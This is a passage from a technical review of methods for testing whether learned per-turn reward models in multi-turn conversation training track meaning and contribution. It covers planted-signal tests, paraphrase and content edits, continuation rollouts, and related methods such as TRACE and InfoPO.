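Planted signals have exposed faults in related methods. In multiple instance learning, a model sees labels only for whole groups of items and has to work out which items matter. For example, a tissue sample counts as cancerous if it contains at least one malignant cell. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) built training data with a true signal and an easier, misleading one that broke this rule. The test data changed the misleading signal so that any model relying on it would do worse than guessing. Five of the most prominent neural methods each failed at least one of the paper's three tests. Two less popular methods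 passed the test of the basic rule. Raff and Holt compare their tests to software unit tests, which can reveal a fault but cannot prove there are none.

A similar failure has occurred in reward models for mathematical reasoning. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, after each step, whether the solution so far contained an error. Their first version used the highest estimate as its prediction for the whole solution. It soon gave meaningful estimates only after the last step and a trivial value after every earlier step, because the complete solution was enough to predict the outcome. A turn reward model with this fault could rank conversations well, but its rewards for the earlier turns would not be useful.

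They addressed this by combining the estimates with softmax weights during training, so that every step affected the loss. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first faulty step, this version scored 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.5 for an implicit process reward model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Separately, Jia and colleagues derived each solution's outcome from human labels of its steps, then hid the step labels. A model trained on those outcomes alone performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. Outcome scores can therefore teach a model to locate errors, at least in math and when the outcomes are accurate. Norm-ITPO's softmax does not have the same effect because it only rescales turn rewards the model has already learned.

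For conversations, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) offers a template. Its artificial task has several turns, and the researchers decide in advance which ones affect the outcome. In one version, the outcome is the share of those turns that the agent gets right. In another, one of those turns counts only if the agent also got all the earlier ones right. The study assigns credit by fixed rules, so it does not test a learned reward model, but its task could be used to test one.

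A version for ITPO could use four-turn tutoring conversations in which one turn, at a random position, asks for the number that the student left out. The other turns would ask equally long questions about irrelevant details. 80% of conversations where the tutor asks for the right number would have an outcome of 1, as would 20% of those where the tutor asks for a wrong one. Picking a turn at random would find the decisive one a quarter of the time, as would any rule based on position or length. The student's replies should follow a fixed script at first. In a second version they could vary, to show how much of the credit for a student's helpful reply goes to the tutor's next turn.

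The training data could also contain a misleading cue, such as a stock phrase that appears in the decisive turn whenever that turn is good. The phrase and the content would then point to the same turn during training, so we could not tell from good training performance which one the model had used. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* sets up this problem deliberately. Its prompts contain a perfectly reliable cue to the correct answer, and the implicit reward ranked 100% of the logged training pairs correctly. The test conversations should therefore put the phrase in one turn and the useful question in another. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes a similar change to artificial data, keeping the features that should matter and replacing the others with those of a random response.

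The topics should vary too, because a reward model can respond to meaning and still learn the wrong rule. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods. In each training set, four items came from the same group, such as fruits, so the right choice was always the item that wasn't a fruit. On other groups, the model often did no better than chance, or one in five. It had apparently learned to avoid the training group instead of picking the item that differed from the rest.

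Finally, a planted test should include both decisive successes and decisive mistakes. Suppose half of the reference model's replies at the decisive turn are good. The limit given earlier then caps the average reward of the good replies at β log 2, which is about 0.0035 at β = 0.005. In the shuffled example, length alone gave a 300-token turn a reward of −0.19, more than 50 times as large in magnitude. The negative rewards of bad replies have no such limit. The method should therefore find planted mistakes much more easily than common successes, and a combined score for best and worst turns, like the 48 out of 64, could hide the difference.

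## Changing the wording, the content or the context of a turn

Researchers can also test a reward model without retraining it, by editing the conversations it scores. If a turn's reward is based on meaning, it should stay about the same when the turn is reworded and change when a small edit alters the content.

A reward model has to pass both tests, because it can pass either one without tracking meaning. A program that gives every turn a reward of 0.3 passes the rewording test perfectly. A typo detector can pass the content test if the wrong versions happen to contain more typos than the right ones.

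No published study appears to have run both tests on learned per-turn rewards. The closest example comes from Rafailov and colleagues, whose token rewards singled out two planted errors in a summary of a salary negotiation. But several studies have tested reward models that score single replies, and some of those models use the same log-ratio as ITPO.

### What paraphrasing does to implicit reward models

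*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model takes the network's hidden representation of the whole reply, which is a list of numbers, and combines those numbers into one score using learned weights. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio, as ITPO does. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs of better and worse replies, with the same loss.

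In a small controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to favour agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On reworded replies, the explicit models still always gave the higher reward to the reply that agreed, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have favoured agreement half the time, so the implicit models were consistently giving higher rewards to replies that disagreed.

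A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds for each. Some reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between chat replies, and others from RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat replies or translate them into French or Spanish. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the reward models ranked correctly.

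| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New chat replies | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated chat replies | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New math solutions | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Math solutions from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

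The explicit chat models were more accurate than the implicit ones on paraphrases and translations, but they also lost more accuracy there (8.7 points against 4.4). The implicit models were already less accurate on ordinary new replies. Razin and colleagues think that wording explains this gap too, because new replies resemble the training replies in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but the chat results are much weaker evidence for it than the controlled experiment.

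The implicit models did better than the explicit ones when the subject changed. After training on chat, they ranked 72.0% of math and code pairs correctly, compared with 62.1%. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. The results suggest that implicit models have a specific weakness with unfamiliar wording, not that they generalise worse in every way.

### Why raising one reply can lower its paraphrase

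Razin and colleagues explain the weakness by working out how one training step changes the reward of a reply not in the training data. They assume the hidden representations stay fixed, although all parameters could change in the experiments.

An explicit model's reward for a new reply rises if the reply's hidden representation is more similar to that of the better training reply than to that of the worse one. These representations often encode meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the better reply tends to rise too.

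For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new reply and one from a training reply. Each pair contributes the similarity of the contexts before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + a

Here p is the probability of the new token at the training token's position, and q is the probability of the training token at the new token's position. The overlap a is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of each token's probability at one position times its probability at the other.

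Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.4 in both places, and many other tokens share the rest. The overlap is then about 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the better training reply begins with "Yes", the coefficient for a new reply that also begins with "Yes" is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. For one that begins with "Sure", it is −0.48. The training step therefore raises the reward of "Yes" and lowers that of "Sure", although they mean the same thing. This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could replace it, and the effect is largest for good synonyms.

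Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not produce a single correct cycle, so difficulty with writing does not explain the gap.

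The same coefficients apply to ITPO. Its loss uses outcomes instead of pairs, so a training step on a conversation with outcome R and total S changes the reward of other text in proportion to R − σ(S), through the same sum over tokens. Wang and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' paper as a reason to prefer turn rewards to token rewards, which they consider more prone to overfitting. But Razin and colleagues scored whole replies by adding up the log-ratios of all their tokens, so adding up token rewards over a turn doesn't remove the problem.

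ITPO may still be less sensitive to wording than the controlled experiment suggests. That experiment used only eight training replies, while ITPO's reward model is trained on eight new conversations per prompt in every iteration, which contain more ways of saying similar things. The training target could also matter, since Gao and colleagues got better step scores from a log-ratio by training it on partial answers.

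### Rewording and small errors in other reward models

Rewording also affects explicit reward models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the prompts and replies in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The changes include paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and code comments. Some could justifiably lower a reply's score, since a reply wrapped in quotation marks looks worse. Most of the changes therefore apply equally to the better and the worse reply, and the benchmark tests whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order.

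All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. The best classifier on the original data was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. Even when the ranking stayed the same, the rewards often changed a lot. This matters for ITPO because Norm-ITPO's softmax uses the sizes of the turn sums as well as their order.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar rewards. They had a language model paraphrase each training reply, then added a penalty to the loss for the squared difference between the two rewards. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

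| Type of prompt | Standard: original text | Standard: changed text | With penalty: original text | With penalty: changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Math and code | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The penalty made the model more robust to changes that were not in its training data, but it lowered accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, it also lowered accuracy on the changed text.

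Wang and colleagues could add a similar penalty to ITPO's loss by paraphrasing turns. They would then need the content test even more, because a strong enough penalty pushes a reward model towards giving every reply the same reward. Still, consistency seems useful. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) found that more consistent reward models generally correlated better with human ratings on two data sets. Researchers still use Wu and colleagues' benchmark. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests another training method on it.

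One of the 28 changes swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's math problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues made this swap, the accuracy of one leading reward model dropped from over 95% to 73%. Razin and colleagues used the same problems for their math result, in which explicit models scored 98.8% and implicit models 51.5%. Some of that gap may come from how the two kinds of model respond to the format.

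*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors. For most kinds of prompt, the same language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect replies. In one example, a correct reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the reply wrong, but a reward model gave the two versions almost the same reward, 4.48 and 4.47. A longer version with the same error received 4.66.

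Liu and colleagues wrote each reply in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The best reward model overall ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly when both replies had the same style. Its accuracy fell to 46.6%, worse than chance, when the wrong reply had the more elaborate style. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark is still a good template because it varies content and style separately.

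On this benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared implicit models trained with DPO, which use a log-ratio, with explicit classifiers trained on the same data. The DPO models were 2 to 5 points more accurate with all four training sets. Without the reference model's probabilities, they scored only 45% to 54%. A log-ratio can therefore respond to content at least as well as an explicit score, even if it is also sensitive to wording.

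### Removing the question and replacing it

A semantic preference also depends on the messages before a turn. The best available evidence comes from math. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reward models to choose the best of several solutions after removing the question, pairing solutions with the wrong questions, or deleting the second half of each solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

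| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, outcome reward model | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Wrong question and full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

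The outcome reward model kept 7.4 of its 10.4 points of improvement when the question was removed, but did slightly worse than no reward model when given the wrong question. In a separate test, altering the numbers in the question changed the rewards more than removing the question did.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and do not need to understand the problem. But the models evidently compared the solution with the question when there was one, because a model that ignored the question would have done equally well with the right question, the wrong one or none. When the question was missing, they could often infer it from the solution, which usually repeats the important numbers.

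Hiding the history is a weak test for turn rewards. If the reward stays the same, the reward model may either not have used the history or have inferred it from the turn. Changing one relevant fact in the history is a better test because the wording of the turn stays the same.

### A protocol for turns

These studies suggest a set of edits for conversations. Take a student who wants the area of the path around a circular pond. The opening message gives the pond's radius as 6 metres but leaves out the path's width. The tutor's four turns are:

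1. The tutor says that the answer will be in square metres.
2. The tutor asks, "How wide is the path?", and the student replies that it is 2 metres.
3. The tutor explains that the outer radius is 8 metres and that the student should subtract the smaller circle from the larger one.
4. The tutor calculates the area as 28π, or about 88 square metres.

Suppose the reward model ranks turn 2 best. It might do so because turn 2 comes second, is the shortest, contains the words "How wide", is a question, or is a request for the number the tutor needs. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the rank of the tutor's question after each edit.

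| Edit | Position | Length | The words "How wide" | Any question | Semantic preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it as "What width is the path?" | Stays best | Stays best | Falls | Stays best | Stays best |
| Change it to "How deep is the pond?" | Stays best | Stays best | Falls | Stays best | Falls |
| Replace it with "How fast is the train?" from another conversation | Stays best | Stays best | Falls | Stays best | Falls |
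| Add the path's width to the student's opening message | Stays best | Stays best | Stays best | Stays best | Falls |
| Hide all earlier messages | May fall | Stays best | Stays best | Stays best | May fall |
| Exchange turns 1 and 2, with the student's replies | Falls | Stays best | Stays best | Stays best | Stays best |

All the questions have five words, so length can't explain a difference in reward between them. The edit to the opening message is the most informative, because only a semantic preference predicts that the reward will fall. The question about the pond's depth is a harder test than the one about the train, because a reward model that only checked whether a turn matched the topic would reject the train question but accept the pond question.

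An experimenter could also insert the question about the train as an extra turn, but this would move every later turn down by one place. The result can also depend on where the turn is inserted. *CRoS* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted one sentence revealing the answer at different points in a language model's written reasoning. Existing measures of whether the reasoning influenced the answer varied widely with the sentence's position. An experimenter should therefore test an inserted turn at each possible position, using a separate copy of the conversation for each, or avoid the problem by replacing a turn instead.

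These edits are easy to interpret because ITPO's reward for a turn depends only on the turn and the text before it. The student's reply of "2 metres" makes no sense after a question about depth, but this doesn't affect the question's reward. The edit may change the rewards of later turns, however, because it is part of their history, so the experimenter should rank the edited question against the original rewards of turns 3 and 4. For the edits to the history, the experimenter has to recompute the reward of every turn that follows.

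Ranks can hide small effects, so the experimenter should also measure the rewards directly. One way is to write ten versions of the width question and ten of the depth question, using the same sentence patterns, and calculate

D = (average reward for width − average reward for depth) / standard deviation of the rewards for width

If D is near zero, changing the content affects the reward much less than changing the wording does. If D is 3, changing the content moves the reward three times as much as a typical rewording does.

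This test needs more than one conversation. With 100 conversations from different prompts, the share in which the edited turn's reward falls would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The edits should also cover turns the reward model ranks worst. For instance, correcting the invented token in a document draft should raise the draft's reward.

These edits do not separate a turn's quality from its contribution to success. For example, if the student has already given the path's width, asking for it again is a poor reply and also does not improve the chance of success.

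### When the edited text is unfamiliar

The main objection to these tests is that the policy would not have written the edited turns. ITPO's reward model is trained on the policy's own text, so its rewards may depend on the policy's habits of phrasing. A paraphrase by another language model could then receive a lower reward because its wording differs from the training text, even if the rewards also depend on meaning.

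This effect could be large. Suppose that rewording a reply divides the ratio of trained to reference probability by 1.5 at each token. At β = 0.005, as in ITPO's document writing, the reward would fall by about 0.002 per token, or about 0.6 over a 300-token reply, whether or not the paraphrase was accurate.

A partial remedy is to edit every version in the same way, so that all are equally unfamiliar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewriting each reply twice, in order to measure how much one attribute, such as sentiment, affects the reward. When a language model rewrites a positive reply as a negative one, it may also correct typos or change the tone. Comparing the original with the rewrite would mix these side effects with the effect of sentiment. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the negative version as a positive one again, and compares the two rewrites.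 Both contain the side effects, which tend to cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by changing whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The language model corrected the typos while rewriting, although it had been told to change nothing else. In one example, the original review had a reward of −7.6, the version without an initial vowel had −5.6, and the version with the vowel restored also had −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole data set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

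For the pond conversation, a language model would rewrite the tutor's width question as a depth question, then rewrite that as a new width question. The experimenter would compare the depth question with the new width question instead of the tutor's original.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. A log-ratio may violate the second assumption, because the reward for each token depends on all the text before it.

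In ITPO, editing every turn equally could also change the ranking even though every turn keeps its meaning. If unfamiliar wording lowers the reward by 0.002 per token, rewording the whole conversation lowers the reward of a 50-token question by 0.1 and that of a 300-token solution by 0.6. Comparing equally long versions of the same turn avoids this problem, which is another reason to use D as well as ranks.

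Researchers could also avoid outside rewriters by having the policy write many replies to the same message. People would then look for pairs that say the same thing in different words, and pairs that use similar words but differ in an important fact. Because the policy wrote every reply, none would contain another model's writing patterns. Useful pairs might be rare, especially among long drafts, but there should be plenty among short tutoring questions.

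Unfamiliar wording can explain why a reward falls after an accurate paraphrase, but it is a poor explanation for a reward that stays the same when "How wide is the path?" becomes "How deep is the pond?" If rewards stayed the same after such changes in most conversations, that would be strong evidence against a semantic preference.

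## Replaying conversations to measure what a turn contributed

Editing a turn can show what its reward responds to, but not whether the turn helped the conversation succeed. To measure that, a researcher can return to a point in a recorded conversation and generate many new continuations from there, called continuation rollouts.

### The estimate and its error

The policy and the simulated user complete the conversation n times from just before turn k and n times from just after it. The estimated contribution is

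C_k = (average outcome from after turn k) − (average outcome from before turn k)

In the rollouts from before the turn, the policy writes a new reply each time, so C_k compares the recorded reply with the policy's usual replies at that point. The rollouts from after the turn begin before the user has answered, so the simulated user writes a new answer each time, which keeps one lucky answer from inflating the turn's contribution. A further set, starting after the user's recorded answer, would measure the effect of that answer separately.

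The standard error of the estimate is

SE = √( s²_before/n + s²_after/n )

where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, s² is p(1 − p), with p the success rate. Suppose 40% of conversations succeed from before the turn and 60% from after it, with 32 rollouts each. The contribution is 20 percentage points and the standard error is √(0.24/32 + 0.24/32), or about 12 points. The 95% interval runs from −4 to 44, so the turn may not have helped at all.

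The last column of the table gives the chance of ranking two turns correctly when their true contributions are 20 and 10 points and both estimates have the standard error shown.

| Rollouts from each point | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around 20 points | Chance of ranking 20 above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23 | −25 to 65 | 62% |
| 32 | 12 | −4 to 44 | 72% |
| 128 | 6 | 8 to 32 | 88% |
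| 256 | 4 | 12 to 28 | 95% |

Graded outcomes can need fewer rollouts. If BLEU scores varied between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, 32 rollouts from each point would give a standard error of 0.025.

### The cost of ranking every turn

A four-turn conversation has seven starting points for rollouts, one before each turn and one after each of the first three, since the outcome is known after the fourth. For all 400 of ITPO's fixed conversations, 32 rollouts from each point would take about 160,000 new assistant replies, 100 times as many as in the original conversations, and 128 rollouts would take about 640,000. These figures assume that every conversation has four turns and that the eight conversations with the same prompt share the first starting point.

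Replaying the 32 conversations that the experts labelled would take about 65,000 replies at 128 rollouts per point, which is feasible with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The results would also show how often the turn the experts judged best was the one that contributed most.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject tree-structured rollouts in *MICA*, a method for training emotional-support assistants, because the compute required grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. Eight replies at each of four turns would produce 4,096 conversations per prompt. Measuring the turns of a recorded conversation doesn't require such a tree, because the rollouts branch only from the recorded path. The compute required therefore grows much more slowly, although doing this at every training step would still take a lot of it.

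### What rollouts have shown in math

Rollouts first became common as a way to label steps in math solutions, where no user replies. Wang and colleagues cite one such method, Math-Shepherd, and estimate that this approach needs 8 to 10 times as many samples.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used rollouts during training. By default they ran nine from each step and took the difference between successive averages as the step's credit. As the table shows, nine rollouts give only a rough estimate for a single step, but the errors are unbiased and tend to average out over many training examples. They found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

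They also used 256 rollouts per step to check a value model. Its explained variance, the usual summary measure, was 0.7 to 0.9, which made it look well trained. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. ITPO's totals could similarly track outcomes well while its turn rewards missed the turns that mattered.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from ITPO's, tested whether value models at least get the direction of each change right. The team measured the chance of success by running 128 rollouts from each of nine points in about 5,100 math solutions, or 5.9 million rollouts in total. In one case, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the measured chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value model predicted a rise of almost 4. During training, a standard value model's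 agreement with the measured direction fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their alternative adds up one number per token and applies a sigmoid to the running total. It resembles ITPO's reward model, but it has no reference model and learns to predict the outcome from every prefix, not just from the whole text. In a comparison on the same policy's solutions, it got the direction of change right 53.9% of the time, against 51.1% for a standard model with the same loss, excluding changes smaller than one standard error, which are mostly noise. Outcome training can therefore measurably improve the signal and still leave the direction wrong almost half the time. Whole conversational turns may be easier to judge, since a turn often affects the outcome more than a tenth of a math solution does.

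### Simulating the rest of a conversation

ITPO's document-writing and math tasks come from *CollabLLM* (2025). Wang and colleagues say CollabLLM estimates rewards by simulating how a conversation might continue and scoring the results, which is called forward sampling.

The average score after a reply is enough to rank replies to the same message, because they all start from the same average. To compare turns at different points in a conversation, the researcher also has to subtract the average before each turn from the average after it. Otherwise a weak reply late in a successful conversation would look better than an excellent question near the start of a difficult one.

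### TRACE: how much closer the answer became

Some methods avoid rollouts by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to existing text. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in July, score the tool calls of agents that search documents to answer a question. After each call, a frozen copy of the untrained agent assigns a probability to the known correct answer. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability per token of that answer after k calls. The remaining gap is

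d_k = −ℓ_k + ε

where ε is a small constant, set to 0.1 in training. The credit for the next call is

δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69. A call that leaves the gap unchanged gets zero credit, and one that widens it gets negative credit.

In one example from Tao and colleagues, the agent has to find the venue of a boxing match. They print a credit for each step, but the numbers appear to be plain changes in ℓ instead of the log-ratios in the formula. At ε = 0.1, a log-ratio of 5.86 would require an average log-probability of about −35 per token, which is implausibly low. The last column applies the formula to the printed numbers, assuming the model ends up certain of the answer.

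| Step | Printed credit | Credit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the match | +0.88 | +0.14 |
| Open a match report that names the venue | +5.86 | +4.09 |
| Search the report for confirmation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Write the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Either way, the report gets nearly all the credit and the redundant check gets none. But the search made it possible to open the report. Rollouts would credit the search if it raised the chance of finding the report later, while the one-step formula credits only evidence that already makes the answer easier to predict. Tao and colleagues recognise this problem, so in training they give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls.

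To validate the formula, they added up the credits in each of 830 runs, which contained 3,742 tool calls in total. The sums correlated with success at 0.71, compared with 0.60 for plain changes in log-probability. But the credits in a run always add up to log(d_0/d_T), where T is the number of calls. The sum depends only on the first and last gaps, so this check cannot show whether the right calls received the credit. The evidence about single calls is ten worked examples, five successes and five failures.

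TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for long or open-ended outputs, which would include ITPO's document drafts. TRACE could suit math tutoring, where a researcher could track how predictable the correct answer becomes as the student reveals the problem. The credit would then cover the tutor's question and the student's reply together, including any luck in the reply.

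### InfoPO: whether the user's answer changed the next reply

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, don't need a known answer. They credit a turn when the feedback it draws out changes what the agent does next. For a next reply of L tokens, the reward for the current turn is

r = (1/L) × sum over those tokens of [ log π(token | history with feedback) − log π(token | history with placeholder) ]

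where π is the policy. The placeholder, "No information found.", replaces the user's answer or tool result. Both terms use the reply that the agent actually wrote, so the method needs extra probability calculations but no new conversations.

When the tutor asks how wide the path around a pond is, the student answers 2 metres. The tutor's next reply, 20 tokens long, gives the outer radius as 8 metres. If the policy gives the token "8" a probability of 0.90 with the student's answer and 0.05 with the placeholder in its place, and the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the question's reward is (log 18)/20, or about 0.14.

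Kong and colleagues checked these rewards on customer-service tasks. The average effect on the next step was 0.380 for actions that their rules classed as good and 0.017 for meaningless actions, such as invalid or repeated tool calls. Of the top 10% of turns by reward, 59% were targeted clarifying questions and 12% were generic open questions. The rewards correlated only weakly with response length (0.16).

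These results show that the reward can identify informative turns, but the information can be wrong. If the student mistakenly says 3 metres, the tutor will give an outer radius of 9, and the question may earn the same 0.14 even though the chance of a correct answer has fallen. ITPO's simulated users are designed to make such mistakes. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the information reward with the task outcome. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 with both signals and 0.312 with the information reward alone.

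### Removing a turn

Another way to measure a turn's importance is to remove it. The simplest way is to delete the turn, keep everything after it and score the edited conversation, but later messages may then make no sense. If the tutor's question about the path is deleted, the student's "2 metres" no longer has a question to answer, and any drop in the score may come from the confusing transcript rather than the loss of the question.

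It is better to replace the turn with a neutral reply, such as "Please go on", and generate a new continuation. This measures something different from C_k. Suppose a well-trained tutor almost always asks about the missing width. The chance of success might be 78% before the recorded question and 80% after it, so C_k is only 2 points. If a neutral reply would have lowered the chance to 30%, the question raised it by 50 points relative to that reply. C_k is small because the tutor would probably have asked anyway, even though the question was important.

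C_k is usually the more relevant number for training, because it shows whether to raise this reply's probability relative to the policy's alternatives. A person choosing the best turn may have something closer to the other comparison in mind.

The choice of replacement can affect the result, so researchers should try several. Kong and colleagues compared four placeholders for missing feedback, including random tokens. The average effect on the next reply stayed between 0.193 and 0.220, and none differed from the default by a statistically significant amount. This is reassuring for their measure, but replacing an assistant's reply could have larger effects than replacing feedback.

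### A test for learned turn rewards

To test ITPO directly, a researcher would measure C_k for every turn and compute its rank correlation with the turn reward S_k within each conversation. Working within conversations keeps the low rewards throughout failed conversations from inflating the correlation.

Position needs to be treated separately because if C_k and S_k both tend to be high at turn 1, they will correlate even when the reward doesn't depend on the content of that turn. In emotional-support dialogues, Zhang and colleagues found that the sum of a turn's judged reward and all later rewards rose with the turn number, although the rewards of single turns showed no trend. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, information rewards became concentrated in the first few turns as training went on.

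The researcher can remove this effect by subtracting the average for each position:

C′_k = C_k − average C at position k

S′_k = S_k − average S at position k

The averages should come from many conversations in the same task. The researcher computes Spearman's rank correlation between C′ and S′ within each conversation, then takes the mean of these correlations. With four turns, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.58 under random ranking, so one conversation provides almost no evidence. The mean over 100 conversations from different prompts would have a standard error of about 0.06.

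Noise in C_k lowers the correlation. If true contributions have a standard deviation of 15 points and each estimate has a standard error of 12, only about 60% of the variation in the estimates is real. Even a perfect turn reward would then correlate with the estimates at roughly √0.6, or 0.77. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by splitting the rollouts in half and checking how well the two sets of estimates agree.

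A turn's contribution can be measured in percentage points or in log-odds, and the two scales can rank turns in opposite orders. A rise in the probability of success from 40% to 60% is 20 points, or 0.81 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 98% is only 8 points but 1.69 in log-odds. The researcher should therefore choose one scale in advance or report both. ITPO's rewards may be closer to changes in log-odds than to changes in percentage points, because its loss compares the outcome with σ(S). Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the true change in log-odds at a token equals the log of the ratio of the token's probability among continuations that succeed to its probability among those that fail.

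A cleaner version of the test compares replies that have the same position and the same chance of success beforehand. The researcher takes one recorded history, has the policy write eight replies to it, and measures the average outcome after each. If the turn reward is unrelated to contribution, the reply with the highest turn reward will have the best average outcome only about one time in eight. Comparing the result with a rule that picks the longest reply would show whether the turn reward identifies helpful replies better than length does.

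Wang and colleagues' main experiments on ITPO do not include a replay test. Two results on math reasoning come close: the test of direction in *TPPO*, which used value models instead of log-ratio rewards, and the correlation of 0.02 that Gao and colleagues found between the value change at a single token and the success of one fresh completion. Neither result shows how well a reward for a whole conversational turn would do.

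### When human labels and contributions disagree

A turn's quality can differ from its contribution, so a turn reward may match the experts' labels but not measured contribution, or the reverse. A reward that matched only the labels would still be useful for finding well-written replies or showing a reviewer where a conversation went wrong, but it would be a poor guide to credit assignment. One that matched only contribution would suit training, even if it did badly on the best/worst test.

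A per-turn reward could match a turn's measured contribution without depending on meaning. If a judge model gives higher scores to conversations with long replies, long replies will raise the measured outcome, and a reward model that only counts words will appear to predict contribution. Researchers would still need to test the reward model on edited text to find out what the reward responds to.

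### How the policy, the user and the judge affect the result

A turn's contribution depends on how the policy continues the conversation. A question about the path's width might add 60 points if the tutor can use the answer, but only 5 if the tutor then gets the geometry wrong. The same recorded turn can therefore gain or lose value as training improves the policy.

A researcher testing an implicit reward model could reasonably use either of two policies to generate the assistant's turns. Yuan and colleagues' theorem describes a forecast over completions by the reference model, so a test of the theorem should use the reference model. A test of whether the rewards are useful for training should use the current policy. A reward model could pass one test and fail the other.

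The simulated user matters too. Kong and colleagues trained an agent with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then tested it with three versions of the user.

| Simulated user | UserGym (eight interactive tasks) | ColBench (shared programming) | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard instructions | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.203 |
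| GPT-4.1, standard instructions | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.215 |

On τ²-Bench, changing only the user raised the agent's score by up to 24%. The score is for whole tasks, so it does not measure how much each turn's contribution would change. A researcher could measure that by replaying the same conversations with two different users and comparing how the turns rank by contribution.

Replays also need the user's hidden information. Kazemnejad and colleagues could restart a math solution by giving the model the text so far. To restart an ITPO conversation, the researcher also has to give the simulated user the same problem, target document or patient profile. Nobody can reset a real person this way, so replays of real conversations require guessing what the person knew and wanted.

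Finally, the model that judges outcomes makes mistakes. If it reverses a fraction e of all right-or-wrong verdicts at random, the measured contribution is

(1 − 2e) × true contribution

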